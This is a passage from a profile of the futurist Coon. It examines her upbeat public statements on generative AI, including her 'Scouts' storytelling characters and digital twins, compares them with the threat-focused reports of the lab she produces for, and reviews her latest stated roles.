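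She also cited Jason Allen, who won an art contest with an image he made using AI, as evidence that creative work with AI still needs a person. The case shows that a person was involved, but the dispute over his win was largely about whether that involvement was enough to deserve the prize.

Doty describes threatcasting and futurecasting as methods that Coon "has developed". Johnson was using both before Coon's first documented work with the lab, so Doty was probably either being generous to a guest or loosely saying that Coon has developed her own practice with them.

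Coon's own essay is consistent with the summary. She writes that she took up generative AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "Not for the tech. For the possibilities", and treats it as a playground for storytelling. She has made digital characters called "Scouts" that explore possible futures and report back, and she asks workshop teams to design AI-powered time machines. The teams giggle, then "get weird", then create together. The exercise resembles the lab's use of poems to unsettle participants. She says vector mathematics and probability curves underlie the Scouts, but that is true of generative AI in general and doesn't explain how the Scouts work or show whether their reports are any good.

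In the February 2025 interview with Muncy-Silva, she again recommended experimenting with AI tools. She also discussed how women, especially those of Generation X, could help shape generative AI, and explained how she creates digital twins to simplify complex tasks. A digital twin is normally a computer model of a real object, process or person.

None of these statements gives her position on autonomous weapons, regulation or the risk of losing control of AI. Her optimism is compatible with the lab's warnings, because someone can enjoy a tool and still help others plan for its misuse. But someone who had read only the reports that list her as producer would probably expect her to sound much gloomier.

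### Her latest roles

The most recent biography, printed with her essay from 2025 or later, describes her as an applied futurist who designs "future systems" for defence, business, universities and the creative sector. It adds Threatcasting.ai to the organisations she says she co-founded. In the essay, she says she helped design an imaginary national innovation campus for a group of global cities, using probability curves to model how people would move through it.

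The biography doesn't mention the post of chief of staff, so it is unclear whether she still holds it. The February 2025 interview is her latest work with a firm date.
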